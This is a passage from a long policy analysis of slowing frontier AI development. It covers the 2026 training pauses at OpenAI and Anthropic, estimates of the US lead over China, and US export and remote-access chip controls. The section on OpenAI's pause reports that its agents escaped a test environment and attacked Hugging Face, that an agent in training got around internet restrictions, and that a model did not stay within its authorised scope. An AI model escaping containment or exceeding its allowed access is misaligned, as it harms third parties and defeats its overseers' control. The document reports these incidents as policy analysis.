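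Leicht recommends preparing all three kinds of pacing and using them in sequence. If no workable design exists when politicians become alarmed, he expects them to choose something blunt, such as shutting down a laboratory, banning new models or ordering companies to use all their compute for customers. AI Futures Project lists the customer-only order as its first option, as a stopgap until rules that allow training to resume are ready. This order is easier to check than a 15% cap because it allows no internal research, including safety research.

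## Do other developers make up for what one gives up?

The delays in the previous section are based on a rule that covers every leading developer. If only one company or country slows down, the others carry on, and the most advanced AI keeps improving at the pace of whoever is ahead. The closest thing to a real test of a partial restriction came in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped part of their work while their competitors continued.

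### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the pause lasted two weeks and covered the latest models intended for deployment. The company also put its largest planned RL run on hold and did "smaller-scale training and evaluations" in the meantime. In its research clusters, it stopped frontier models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then allowed some of this work again case by case.

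OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning on its latest models under tighter controls, but much of the work on Astra, its next flagship, remained suspended with no date for resuming, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack*. 80,000 Hours (2026) puts the pause in the largest training run at a few weeks. OpenAI then released Astra.

OpenAI stopped much more in September, after an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions. The company said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. The pause had no end date. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. A few days later, news broke that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in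 October. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Parrack estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release have together set OpenAI back by weeks to months.

Anthropic said on 31 August that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, for several weeks. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks. He said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if it wasn't satisfied with its safety progress by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that small-scale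 research continued. Anthropic had also moved several dozen technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from its RL, pre-training and inference teams, and was moving more than 100 others.

Outsiders can't verify much of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to proceed. But Anthropic had already told investors in its October prospectus that it had delayed pre-training "for more than a month", and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The delay is probably real, but outsiders can't confirm its exact length.

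### What replaced the paused work

Each of these pauses restricted particular work but left the company with all its chips and most of its compute free for other uses. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, cites an estimate by the firm SemiAnalysis of how OpenAI and Anthropic together use their compute. Pre-training falls from 67% of the total in early 2024 to a projected 7% by late 2026, while post-training, which includes RL, rises from about 5% to 55%. If Anthropic's own split is similar, postponing pre-training affected less than a tenth of its compute. That fits Lifland's estimate that the postponement will hardly delay dangerous capabilities. A halt to all post-training would affect far more compute, but OpenAI's August pause covered only part of it, for two weeks.

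Two less visible measures may slow the companies more. One is Anthropic's transfer of staff. By Greenblatt's formula, moving a tenth of a company's research labour to other work slows software progress by about 6% while those people are away. The other is OpenAI's new monitoring system, which adds an estimated 20% to the compute needed for the inference it monitors. The same chips can then do about 17% less of that inference, and this reduction continues after training resumes.

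Both companies also kept releasing products. OpenAI released another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, around the time it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches. By the end of November, according to Freedom Bunker, it had paused general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's announcement. This is weak evidence that investors were unconcerned, because MSCI added the stock to its global indexes the same day, which forced index funds to buy it.

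Google filled some of the gap for customers who had been waiting for GPT-6.1 Astra. Freedom Bunker counts four Gemini 4 frontier models released between mid-October and 18 November, and Google says the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. But Google must have begun work on at least the first of these models before OpenAI's September pause, so the releases don't show that it sped up in response.

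Nobody knows how fast OpenAI and Anthropic would have progressed if they hadn't paused. METR measured Anthropic's acceleration, but over a period that includes the August pause. Parrack suggests that a steadier pace might not slow development at all if it prevents the accidents that force companies to stop. His evidence is OpenAI's difficult summer, but he doesn't have a more cautious company of the same size to compare it with.

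Simple arithmetic at least gives an upper limit. Suppose a company is L months ahead of its nearest rival and stops entirely for P months, while the rival continues at its usual pace. The best model available anywhere then arrives later by

delay = the smaller of P and L

A six-week stop by a company with a three-month lead delays the frontier by six weeks. If the lead is only two weeks, the same stop delays it by two weeks, and a stop by a company that isn't ahead doesn't delay it at all. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so even a long pause by one of them would delay the frontier by a few months at most. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result.

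The rival might also react. 80,000 Hours argues that a company that holds back loses customers, investors and researchers to its competitors, which would help them go faster. Once AI does all the work of AI research, a rival could gain several months of progress during a one-month pause. Competition can also weaken safety rules. Since 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed it to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In August, Altman said the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*.

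Companies also sometimes copy each other's precautions. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising to admit independent evaluators. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying training, so this is little evidence that rivals would match a delay.

### Would Chinese developers slow down too?

The same formula seems to apply to countries. If the United States slows down and China doesn't, the delay to the frontier can't exceed the American lead. This assumes that Chinese developers progress independently, which ChinaTalk disputes in a December 2026 analysis.

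Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. ChinaTalk estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese developers couldn't follow American work. It derives this figure from IFP's estimate of the lead that American companies' much greater compute should produce. By these estimates, Chinese developers gain six or seven months by following. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after the cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind another.

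Distillation accounts for much of the gain from following, but Chinese developers can also adopt efficiency improvements that American companies have already shown to work, and they can pick up ideas from blog posts and conversations, or steal them. They also save money by waiting. American companies pay a premium for the newest datasets and RL environments, and the sellers often offer the same products to others for far less a few months later.

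ChinaTalk applies this to two kinds of American slowdown:

- **Restricted inputs.** The United States limits research compute or the use of AI to automate research. American models improve more slowly, so Chinese developers have less new work to follow and slow down as well, though by less. ChinaTalk expects this to cost a good part of the American lead but probably not all of it.
- **Delayed releases.** American companies build new models as fast as before but test them for longer before releasing them. If following is worth about six months to Chinese developers and each release comes six months later, they lose roughly what they had gained. ChinaTalk expects the real gap to hold steady or even widen.

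Delaying releases may therefore protect the American lead best, but only restricting inputs slows AI development in the United States. ChinaTalk suggests doing both. It also argues that American companies would lose revenue in a slowdown, but Chinese companies wouldn't necessarily gain it.

A recent case supports the idea that followers depend on access. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. One reason was that American companies had become better at preventing distillation, according to an anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA in *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that he expects such measures to first affect post-training for the smaller updates between flagship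 models. The large pre-training runs for new flagships depend more on compute. If he is right, delaying American releases would slow Chinese updates within months but do less to delay the next Chinese flagship, unless the United States also restricted access to its chips.

The estimate of six or seven months is uncertain. IFP based its figure for distillation on scarce evidence, such as experiments by the Chinese company DeepSeek with its R1 model. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, denies that distillation explains the gains of its latest model and credits changes to the model's architecture. ChinaTalk also assumes that Chinese companies don't find better algorithms faster than their richer American rivals. It cites Anson Ho, who sees little reason to expect them to, because companies with more compute can run more experiments.

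A slowdown would take some months to affect followers, because they could keep learning from models that are already public. Delaying releases works only if the unreleased models stay secret. Parrack warns that China could close much or all of the lead overnight by stealing the parameters of American models, and that American companies aren't on track to protect themselves against a state.

### How much lead does a slowdown need?

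Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that the American lead over China limits how much democracies can slow down. If they slow by more than that, he writes in a passage that Qian quotes, Chinese projects will pull ahead. To see what this implies, suppose Chinese developers keep improving at today's rate while American companies run at a fraction s of it. The gap then shrinks by 1 − s months every month, and a lead of L months lasts

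L / (1 − s) months

The United States has given up exactly L months of progress by the time its lead is gone, whatever pace it chose. A slower pace only uses up the lead sooner.

| Lead | If US development stops | If it runs at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months, measured by public releases | 7 | 14 |
| 9 months, counting unreleased models | 9 | 18 |
| 13.5 months, without the gains from following | 13.5 | 27 |

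*Months until Chinese developers could take the lead. The second row adds ChinaTalk's allowance of two months for models that American companies keep to themselves.*

If ChinaTalk is right, the last row applies. A developer can get closer to the leader by following it but can't pass it that way, so Chinese developers would have to make up the full 13.5 months themselves to take the lead.

Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. He also puts the American lead at rarely more than six to 12 months, so by his figures the United States could gain at most one extra year by slowing down alone. With a lead of 13.5 months, it could gain a little over a year. A second year would require a wider lead or Chinese cooperation, and Amodei wants the government to pursue both, through export controls and an international agreement. Whether the US could adopt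 a 15% cap on research compute without losing its lead also depends on which estimate of the lead is right. By the previous section's calculation, the cap would delay an intelligence explosion that is a year away by seven to 12 months. A seven-month lead would cover only the low end of that range, while a 13.5-month lead would cover all of it.

Chinese developers might also be unable to sustain today's rate of progress on their own. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory does research 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese rival at equal capability. If so, the American laboratory could slow to 53% of its present pace and still match its rival, so its lead would stop shrinking. A 15% cap reduces research to nearly that level at first. The lead then wouldn't limit how long the United States could continue at the reduced pace. Chinese developers would still narrow the gap at first, because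 they could keep copying what American companies had already done.

Others, including Mowshowitz, think the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the advantage in compute alone at one to two years. Tang Jie of Z.ai has warned that the gap may be widening unseen because American companies keep many models unreleased, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. But when Elon Musk predicted in June that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable model in early 2027, Tang replied that it "won't take that long", according to Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

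Qian doubts that a better estimate would settle the matter. Several people in Washington told her that a larger lead would make them more comfortable with a slowdown, but none could say how large it had to be. She concludes from American policy that the implicit answer is always "the larger, the better". 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, who took a lead of six to nine months as a reason against a limited slowdown because "every month counts". Trump himself opposes slowing down because "whoever wins AI wins", according to Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026).

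Qian thinks the fear of China persists because people count advantages that matter little at the frontier. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but its developers lack the advanced chips to use it for AI. It trains many talented engineers, but 87 of 100 leading Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025. If such advantages keep people worried no matter how far ahead American models are, a larger lead won't persuade them to accept a slowdown. One way to enlarge the lead is also to let AI speed up American research, which pacing is supposed to restrain.

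A government could avoid this by deciding in advance how much delay it wants and how it will measure the lead. Public releases would be a poor measure if companies also delayed them. If American companies held their models back for an extra six months, the public gap could fall from seven months to about one before the lack of new models to follow affected Chinese developers. The lead would seem almost gone, even though the unreleased American models were as far ahead as before.

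## What have the US controls on China's compute shown?

The American lead over China in AI rests largely on compute, and since 2022 the United States has tried to protect that lead by restricting exports of AI chips. No other limit on AI capacity has applied to so many developers for so long. The controls therefore offer the best evidence of how developers replace compute that a government denies them and how far their models fall behind when they can't replace enough.

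In October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, began requiring licences for sales to China of all chips above certain performance levels. It tightened the limits a year later. Nvidia designed a slower chip, the H20, to comply. The bureau restricted the H20 in April 2025 and lifted that restriction in July, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). In January 2026, the bureau began to allow sales of the much faster H200, which computes at the same speed as the H100 but has more memory. Sales of each chip model to China may reach 50% of its sales to American buyers, and the US government collects a 25% fee, according to *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) from CNAS, a Washington think tank.

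### Where China's compute comes from

Chinese developers use chips made at home, imported legally, smuggled in or rented abroad. In 2024, Nvidia legally delivered about one million GPUs to China, while Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. But most of the Nvidia chips were slowed-down models such as the H20. China bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the April 2025 restriction, and by Epoch AI's count they equalled only about 220,000 H100s.

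CNAS estimates China's domestic production in 2026 at 390,000 H200-equivalents, the average of a lower forecast of about 230,000 and a higher one of about 550,000. The lower forecast assumes that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits how many chips Huawei can finish. Researchers found in 2024 that Huawei had probably also obtained foreign-made chips, using a front company to buy nearly three million from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC for its Ascend processors.

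The H200 rule would let China import up to 890,000 H200-equivalents, more than twice that domestic output. If the bureau also licensed every other chip that the rule allows, the total could reach 2.3 million. China may not want that many. Its customs authorities reportedly told agents in January that H200s could not enter the country, and officials told technology companies not to buy them "unless necessary". Chinese companies were keener to use the chips abroad. ChinaTalk reports that Alibaba and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, but the bureau returned the applications without acting on them.

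Smuggled chips are harder to count. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute. It used two methods. Indictments and press reports about chips diverted from the legal supply chain gave a median estimate of 530,000, and the size of the Chinese resale market gave 700,000. Public allegations cover nearly 300,000. The rest of the first estimate depends on a guess about how much smuggling goes undetected, and Epoch AI thinks that authorities and journalists could have found anywhere from 10% to 80% of it.

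Renting grew out of a gap in the US rules, which from October 2023 required a licence to sell advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company in a third country but didn't expressly forbid renting it time on them. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the ten largest importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips made up about a fifth of China's compute in November 2026, or 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Most of the capacity that outsiders can trace to Chinese tenants is at three sites in Johor, in southern Malaysia.

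| Source | H100-equivalents | What the figure covers | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips | 390,000 | Expected output in 2026 | 230,000–550,000 |
| Licensed H200s and similar chips | up to 890,000 | Total that the January 2026 rule permits | up to 2.3 million with other chip types |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | Total through 2025 | 290,000–1.6 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.2 million | In use in November 2026 | no range |

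*Estimates by CNAS (first two rows), Epoch AI and ChinaTalk. The figures cover different periods, so they don't add up to a total.*

The rented share of China's compute is especially uncertain. In April, ChinaTalk put it at more than a third. King (2026) calculates in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could add over 60% to China's own compute, which would make the rented share about 38% of the total.

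Estimates of China's total compute vary just as much. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put it at roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk now estimates that 1.2 million rented chips are a fifth of the total, which implies about 6 million. Growth explains part of the difference. Data centres in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam, whose tenants are probably Chinese, added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. The rest comes from changes in the estimation model, for which ChinaTalk claimed only order-of-magnitude accuracy.

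### Idle chips during a shortage

Press reports in 2025 described new Chinese data centres that were largely unused. This is consistent with Chinese AI companies' statements at the time that a shortage of chips was their main obstacle.

ChinaTalk also estimated China's compute from the demand side. It added a training cluster of about 128,000 H100-equivalents to the chips needed to serve users of Chinese models, which gave a minimum of 558,000. It then assumed that only 20% of the country's chips are in productive use at any time, with the rest in reserve, in transit, between jobs or not fully installed. Dividing 558,000 by 0.2 gives 2.8 million, matching the supply-side estimate. The match depends heavily on the 20% figure, which comes from conversations and other people's guesses. At 40%, the total would be 1.4 million.

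Even if four-fifths of China's chips did no useful work, the United States could still slow research by removing most of them. The binding condition would suggest otherwise, but it assumes that a developer can move its capacity freely, and a country's chips have many owners and are of many kinds. A large training run needs thousands of similar chips with fast connections between them, so idle chips scattered over dozens of small sites can't do that work.

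ChinaTalk's own shares suggest that this rules out at least half of the compute inside China for training a leading model. Rented chips provide a fifth of all Chinese compute but a third of the compute that can train the most advanced models, because they are in much larger clusters. Even if every rented chip is suitable for such training, the suitable total is only three-fifths of China's compute. Chips inside China then provide two-fifths, which is half of the four-fifths they provide overall.

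Software is another obstacle. DeepSeek delayed a model in 2025 after failing to train it on Huawei chips, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). To know when a limit binds, a government needs to measure the spare capacity that restricted developers can use for the restricted work. In China, this is far less than the total capacity of idle chips.

### What is a 16-fold advantage worth?

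The export controls also allow a rough estimate of how long a lack of compute delays developers. IFP's calculation, summarised by ChinaTalk, assumes that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, IFP calculates that this should put American models about 13 months ahead. It estimates that distillation lets Chinese developers make up about 6.5 of those months.

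Sixteen is 2 to the fourth power, so a Chinese laboratory has the compute of an American one after four halvings. If four halvings cost 13 months, each costs 3.25 months, and in general

lag in months = 3.25 × log₂(leader's compute / follower's compute)

By this rule, a country that permanently had half its rival's compute would be about three months behind, and one with a tenth would be 11 months behind. Each chip removed adds more delay than the last, but even very deep cuts would set the follower back only months, as long as its compute and algorithms keep improving at the same rate as the leader's.

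IFP's figures leave a gap of 6.5 months after distillation, close to the measured average of seven. This match only weakly supports IFP's reasoning, because Epoch AI's measurements range from four to 14 months. Distillation could shorten the 13-month gap by anywhere from zero to nine months and the result would still fall within that range. The two assumptions behind the 13 months need to be checked separately.

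The length of the delay depends partly on how fast the follower catches up. A laboratory with less compute reaches the leader's present level once its own effective compute has grown by the ratio between them. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year (fourfold from compute and threefold from algorithms), a 16-fold disadvantage takes log 16 / log 12 = 1.12 years, or 13.4 months, to make up, which is very close to IFP's figure. With the newer, higher estimates of algorithmic progress, the same disadvantage takes only nine or ten months to make up.

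The other assumption is the ratio itself, which 80,000 Hours describes as a 16-fold advantage of the United States over China. The national totals suggest a smaller advantage. Epoch AI's median estimate puts smuggled chips at about 3% of the world's compute and a third of China's, so China had roughly a tenth of the world total at the end of 2025. CNAS cites an American share of about three-quarters early that year, which makes the national ratio about 7 to 1. Parrack uses a ratio of only 3.5 to compare a leading American laboratory with its Chinese counterpart.

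| Compute ratio | Algorithms improve 3-fold a year | 6-fold | 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (Parrack) | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 7 (national totals, end of 2025) | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| 16 (IFP) | 13 | 10 | 9 |

*Expected lead in months from compute alone, if both sides' compute grows fourfold a year.*

Several cells in this table are close to the measured seven months without any contribution from distillation. Distillation would have to explain the most under IFP's combination of a high ratio and slow algorithmic progress. Other evidence does suggest that distillation matters. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that a gap of three to six months could almost double without it, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. But the figure of 6.5 months is much too uncertain to justify the decimal place.

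*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives catch-up rates of 60-fold and 16-fold a year, which mean that the compute needed for a given capability halves every 2 or 2.9 months. At those rates, a laboratory with a sixteenth of the leader's compute and no new chips would reach the leader's present level in eight to 12 months. Because the rates already include the help of stronger models, they support a delay of about three months per halving of compute less well than they first seem to. Anyone who used them and then subtracted 6.5 months for distillation would count that help twice.

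None of these figures isolates the effect of the export controls, and nobody knows how many of the four halvings the controls caused. Chinese companies would probably have less compute even in a free market, because they have less money. 80,000 Hours notes that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

The rule of 3.25 months per halving can at least help estimate the effect of individual decisions. Epoch AI estimates that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Adding the 890,000 chips that the H200 rule permits would increase this by 45%, or about half a doubling, and bring Chinese models forward by about 1.7 months. Adding 2.3 million would bring them forward by about 3.6 months. CNAS says the smaller quantity would be enough to train models that match or exceed the American frontier of January 2026. Even if that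 is correct, the effect on the gap might be modest, because American developers would have advanced further by the time China finished such a model.

### The rule on rented compute

In November 2026, the United States tried to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, requires a licence to supply such chips to any data centre abroad that gives access to a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters or ultimate parents in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A data centre that already has the chips also needs a licence if it later starts renting them to a Chinese company. Data centres that were doing so before the rule have until 17 February 2027 to obtain one.

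The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it counts as about 15,800 units, and the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold applies to one data centre or to several that share work over a network as a single system.

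At half their peak speed, 760 H100s perform about 3 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. That is far less than a leading training run uses, but within the range that Barnett projects for testing a typical new algorithm in 2028. The rule therefore lets Chinese companies rent enough compute for a good deal of research. A developer could apparently also rent just under the limit from each of several unconnected data centres and run separate experiments in them, though it couldn't combine them for a large training run.

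The rule also tries to block some ways around it. It covers access through intermediaries, and if a data centre won't say who its customers are, the chip supplier must treat that as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. A foreign company needs a licence to use the chips to train a model for a Chinese company, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). To make smuggling harder, the rule requires licences for all advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies if the exporter reports the shipments every month. It also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have advanced chips made by foreign factories.

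ChinaTalk notes that a Chinese company could still rent chips in the United States, for example in Virginia, but expects the government to clarify this.

The widest exemption is for "commercial recommender systems", the software that shops and social networks use to choose what to show their users. The bureau exempts them because they "do not pose the same national security threat". A company using the exemption must file with the bureau and use the computing power only for such a system, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). DayOne, which runs the two largest sites in Johor, gets 69% of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform, which ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance. Short-video platforms use recommender systems to choose the next video, but the same chips can also train a language model. Someone would have to check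 what the chips run, a problem that Larsen and Dean's job logs are meant to solve for American companies.

The bureau may also lack the power to regulate rentals. It had previously advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside the export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau had also asked Congress to extend its powers. The bureau now argues that its 2023 rule already prohibited such rentals.

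### Months of compute and months of capability

ChinaTalk modelled how much later China's compute would reach a given total because of the rule, counting only chips in clusters of more than 2,000. By the end of 2028, the delay would be a little over a month for every 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops, or somewhat more than ten months if the rule stopped all of it.

The share of rented compute that the rule stops depends on the rule's scope, the share of applications that the bureau approves, and leakage through intermediaries. This share is the largest unknown in the model and accounts for about half the spread in its results. If the rule covers 95% of rented compute, the bureau approves licences for 5% of that, and a tenth of the rest leaks, the rule stops 81% of rented compute and causes a delay of more than eight months. If the bureau instead approves half and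 a third of the rest leaks, the rule stops 32% and the delay is a little over three months.

Leakage of that size is plausible. US authorities have confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. It is also unclear whether the bureau would refuse licences. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule after critics accused the head of the Commerce Department of stalling action against smuggling. The bureau has published no criteria for approving applications from data centres.

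A delay in compute leads to a shorter delay in capability, because algorithms keep improving in the meantime. Suppose that China's frontier compute would triple every year and that algorithms become three times as efficient over the same period. Effective compute then grows ninefold a year. A shortage that takes ten months to make up with new chips alone takes only five months with new chips and better algorithms together. In general, if compute grows c-fold and efficiency g-fold a year,

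capability delay = compute delay × log c / log(c × g)

This fraction shrinks as chip growth slows. If China's compute only doubled each year, ten months of compute delay would mean about four months of capability delay. On these assumptions, the two cases above would set Chinese models back by one and a half to four months, before any help from distillation or stolen models. ChinaTalk cites that help as another reason the capability gap is probably narrower than the compute gap. It adds that even a copied model needs many chips to serve many users, and that the rule's threshold is low enough to cover those chips too.

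The earlier rule of 3.25 months per halving gives a similar order of magnitude. Losing a third of the compute that can train frontier models is a little over half a halving, or about 1.9 months. This estimate counts only the chips that Chinese companies rent today, while ChinaTalk's model also includes the growth they would have had by 2028.

### The first weeks

Chinese companies began losing access to rented chips before the rule. In early November, after US officials expressed concern, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent. The Business Times, citing The Information, reports that Moonshot later scrapped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips, Nvidia's newer generation, in an Indonesian data centre. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.

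According to the same article, a Reuters report based on anonymous sources, Z.ai had hoped to finish its already delayed flagship, GLM-5.5, by the end of the year, but the new restrictions could push it to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Meanwhile, the company released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model a quarter of the size. Moonshot has released a major model about every six months. It expects this interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute, and its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until the middle of 2027. A source said chips available in China couldn't make up for the loss.

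A delay of about six months for Kimi K4 is several times the 1.9 months calculated above for China as a whole. If a training run of fixed size takes twice as long, the developer must have lost about half the compute it would have used. Moonshot is unusually exposed because it rents its training compute and prefers overseas providers. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Alibaba also relies heavily on overseas data centres, while other Chinese developers mix Nvidia chips with domestic ones. The most advanced Chinese model in mid-2027 may come from a company that rented less of its compute.

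These reports can't yet show how well the rule works. Z.ai missed its November date before the rule could have had much effect, partly because defences against distillation had improved. Moonshot's figures are internal forecasts for a complete loss of access, which hasn't happened. To find replacements, the company has stepped up its efforts to rent compute in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training. The rule applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States, but a Chinese tenant might be harder to notice in Europe.

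The clearest early sign of the rule's effect is a surplus of computing power in Asian data centres, which Bloomberg found after the rule, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Unlike the idle chips inside China, these are suitable for training and stand in large clusters, but their owners are afraid to rent them to Chinese customers, who want them most. The surplus suggests that the threat of future export restrictions can make data centres give up Chinese customers before the February deadline. It might disappear if the bureau grants many licences. If other companies rent the chips instead, the rule, which was meant to protect the American lead, will have reduced China's access to compute without slowing AI development worldwide.

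Tom's Hardware expects the gap between Chinese and American models to grow to about nine months, from three to six, mainly because of the crackdown on distillation. The effects of the two causes will be hard to separate because both causes began in the same few months.

### Do the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Critics argue that the controls create the competitor they are meant to hold back, because Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia have to buy from Huawei, which gives Huawei the income and experience to make better chips. Hindustan Times' *China's Z.ai and America's Self-Defeating AI Strategy*, a 2025 opinion article, makes this case with GLM-4.5, a strong model that Z.ai released about half a year after the United States blacklisted the company. The article stresses that GLM-4.5 runs on only eight H20 chips, but the hardware needed to run a copy of the finished model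 is very weak evidence of how much compute Z.ai needed to develop it.

There is better evidence that Chinese developers are changing suppliers. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* observes that the spread of Chinese-made chips seemed to accelerate as the controls tightened. Those chips already run popular models, and companies are beginning to train on them. DeepSeek is adapting its software to Huawei's, and Z.ai has also worked with Huawei. This work is expensive, but a company has to do most of it only once, and losing access to Nvidia hurts it less afterwards. Kyle Chan told VOA he expects the controls to widen the gap in the near term but make China's AI industry less vulnerable in the long run.

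Manufacturing capacity is also growing. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimates that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, can process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all of this capacity for Huawei's AI processors, it could make tens of millions a year. But each processor needs high-bandwidth memory to become a working AI chip, and because memory is scarce, the lower forecast for 2026 is only 300,000 finished chips.

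Under the binding condition, Chinese production counts as substitution only if the controls cause it. Chips that Huawei would have made and sold anyway were already part of China's planned capacity. At the output CNAS expects for 2026, Huawei would need three years to make as many H100-equivalents as Chinese companies now rent. If output grew by a third in 2027, in step with SMIC's capacity, the increase would be about 130,000, roughly a ninth of the rented total. SemiAnalysis forecast that growth before the November rule, so the increase would not be a response to it.

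Beijing's policy also weakens the argument that selling more American chips would keep China dependent on them. When the United States lifted its restriction on the H20 in 2025, China restricted imports of the chip, and it did something similar with the H200. CNAS suggests that Beijing keeps its rules vague partly to sustain demand for Huawei's products until China no longer needs imports. Chinese companies would therefore have to buy some domestic chips whatever Washington did, although the controls probably made that policy easier to justify.

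Even so, Huawei's chips may remain well behind. Epoch AI concludes that Huawei won't close the gap this decade even if it delivers everything on its roadmap and Chinese memory makers meet their targets. Huawei hopes to make up for its less advanced manufacturing by stacking layers of circuits, but its first AI chip to do so is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to ship a stacked chip made on a far more advanced process. Triolo considers 2027 a critical year for whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western systems, a more modest test than closing the gap.

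The disagreement is partly about time frame. Over the two or three years that most pacing proposals cover, Chinese factories can replace only a small part of the compute the controls remove. Over ten years, they might replace most of it, especially if the controls on chip-making equipment fail. A government that uses the controls to gain time for a slowdown should therefore expect their effect to be largest in the first few years.

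## How much access to models must be withdrawn?

The export controls limit how many American chips Chinese developers can buy or rent. Osmonbekov (2026) noted that, as of June 2026, they did not cover large-scale copying of American models' capabilities. A company that distilled a rival's model, by training its own model on the rival model's answers, broke the rival's terms of service but not the export rules.

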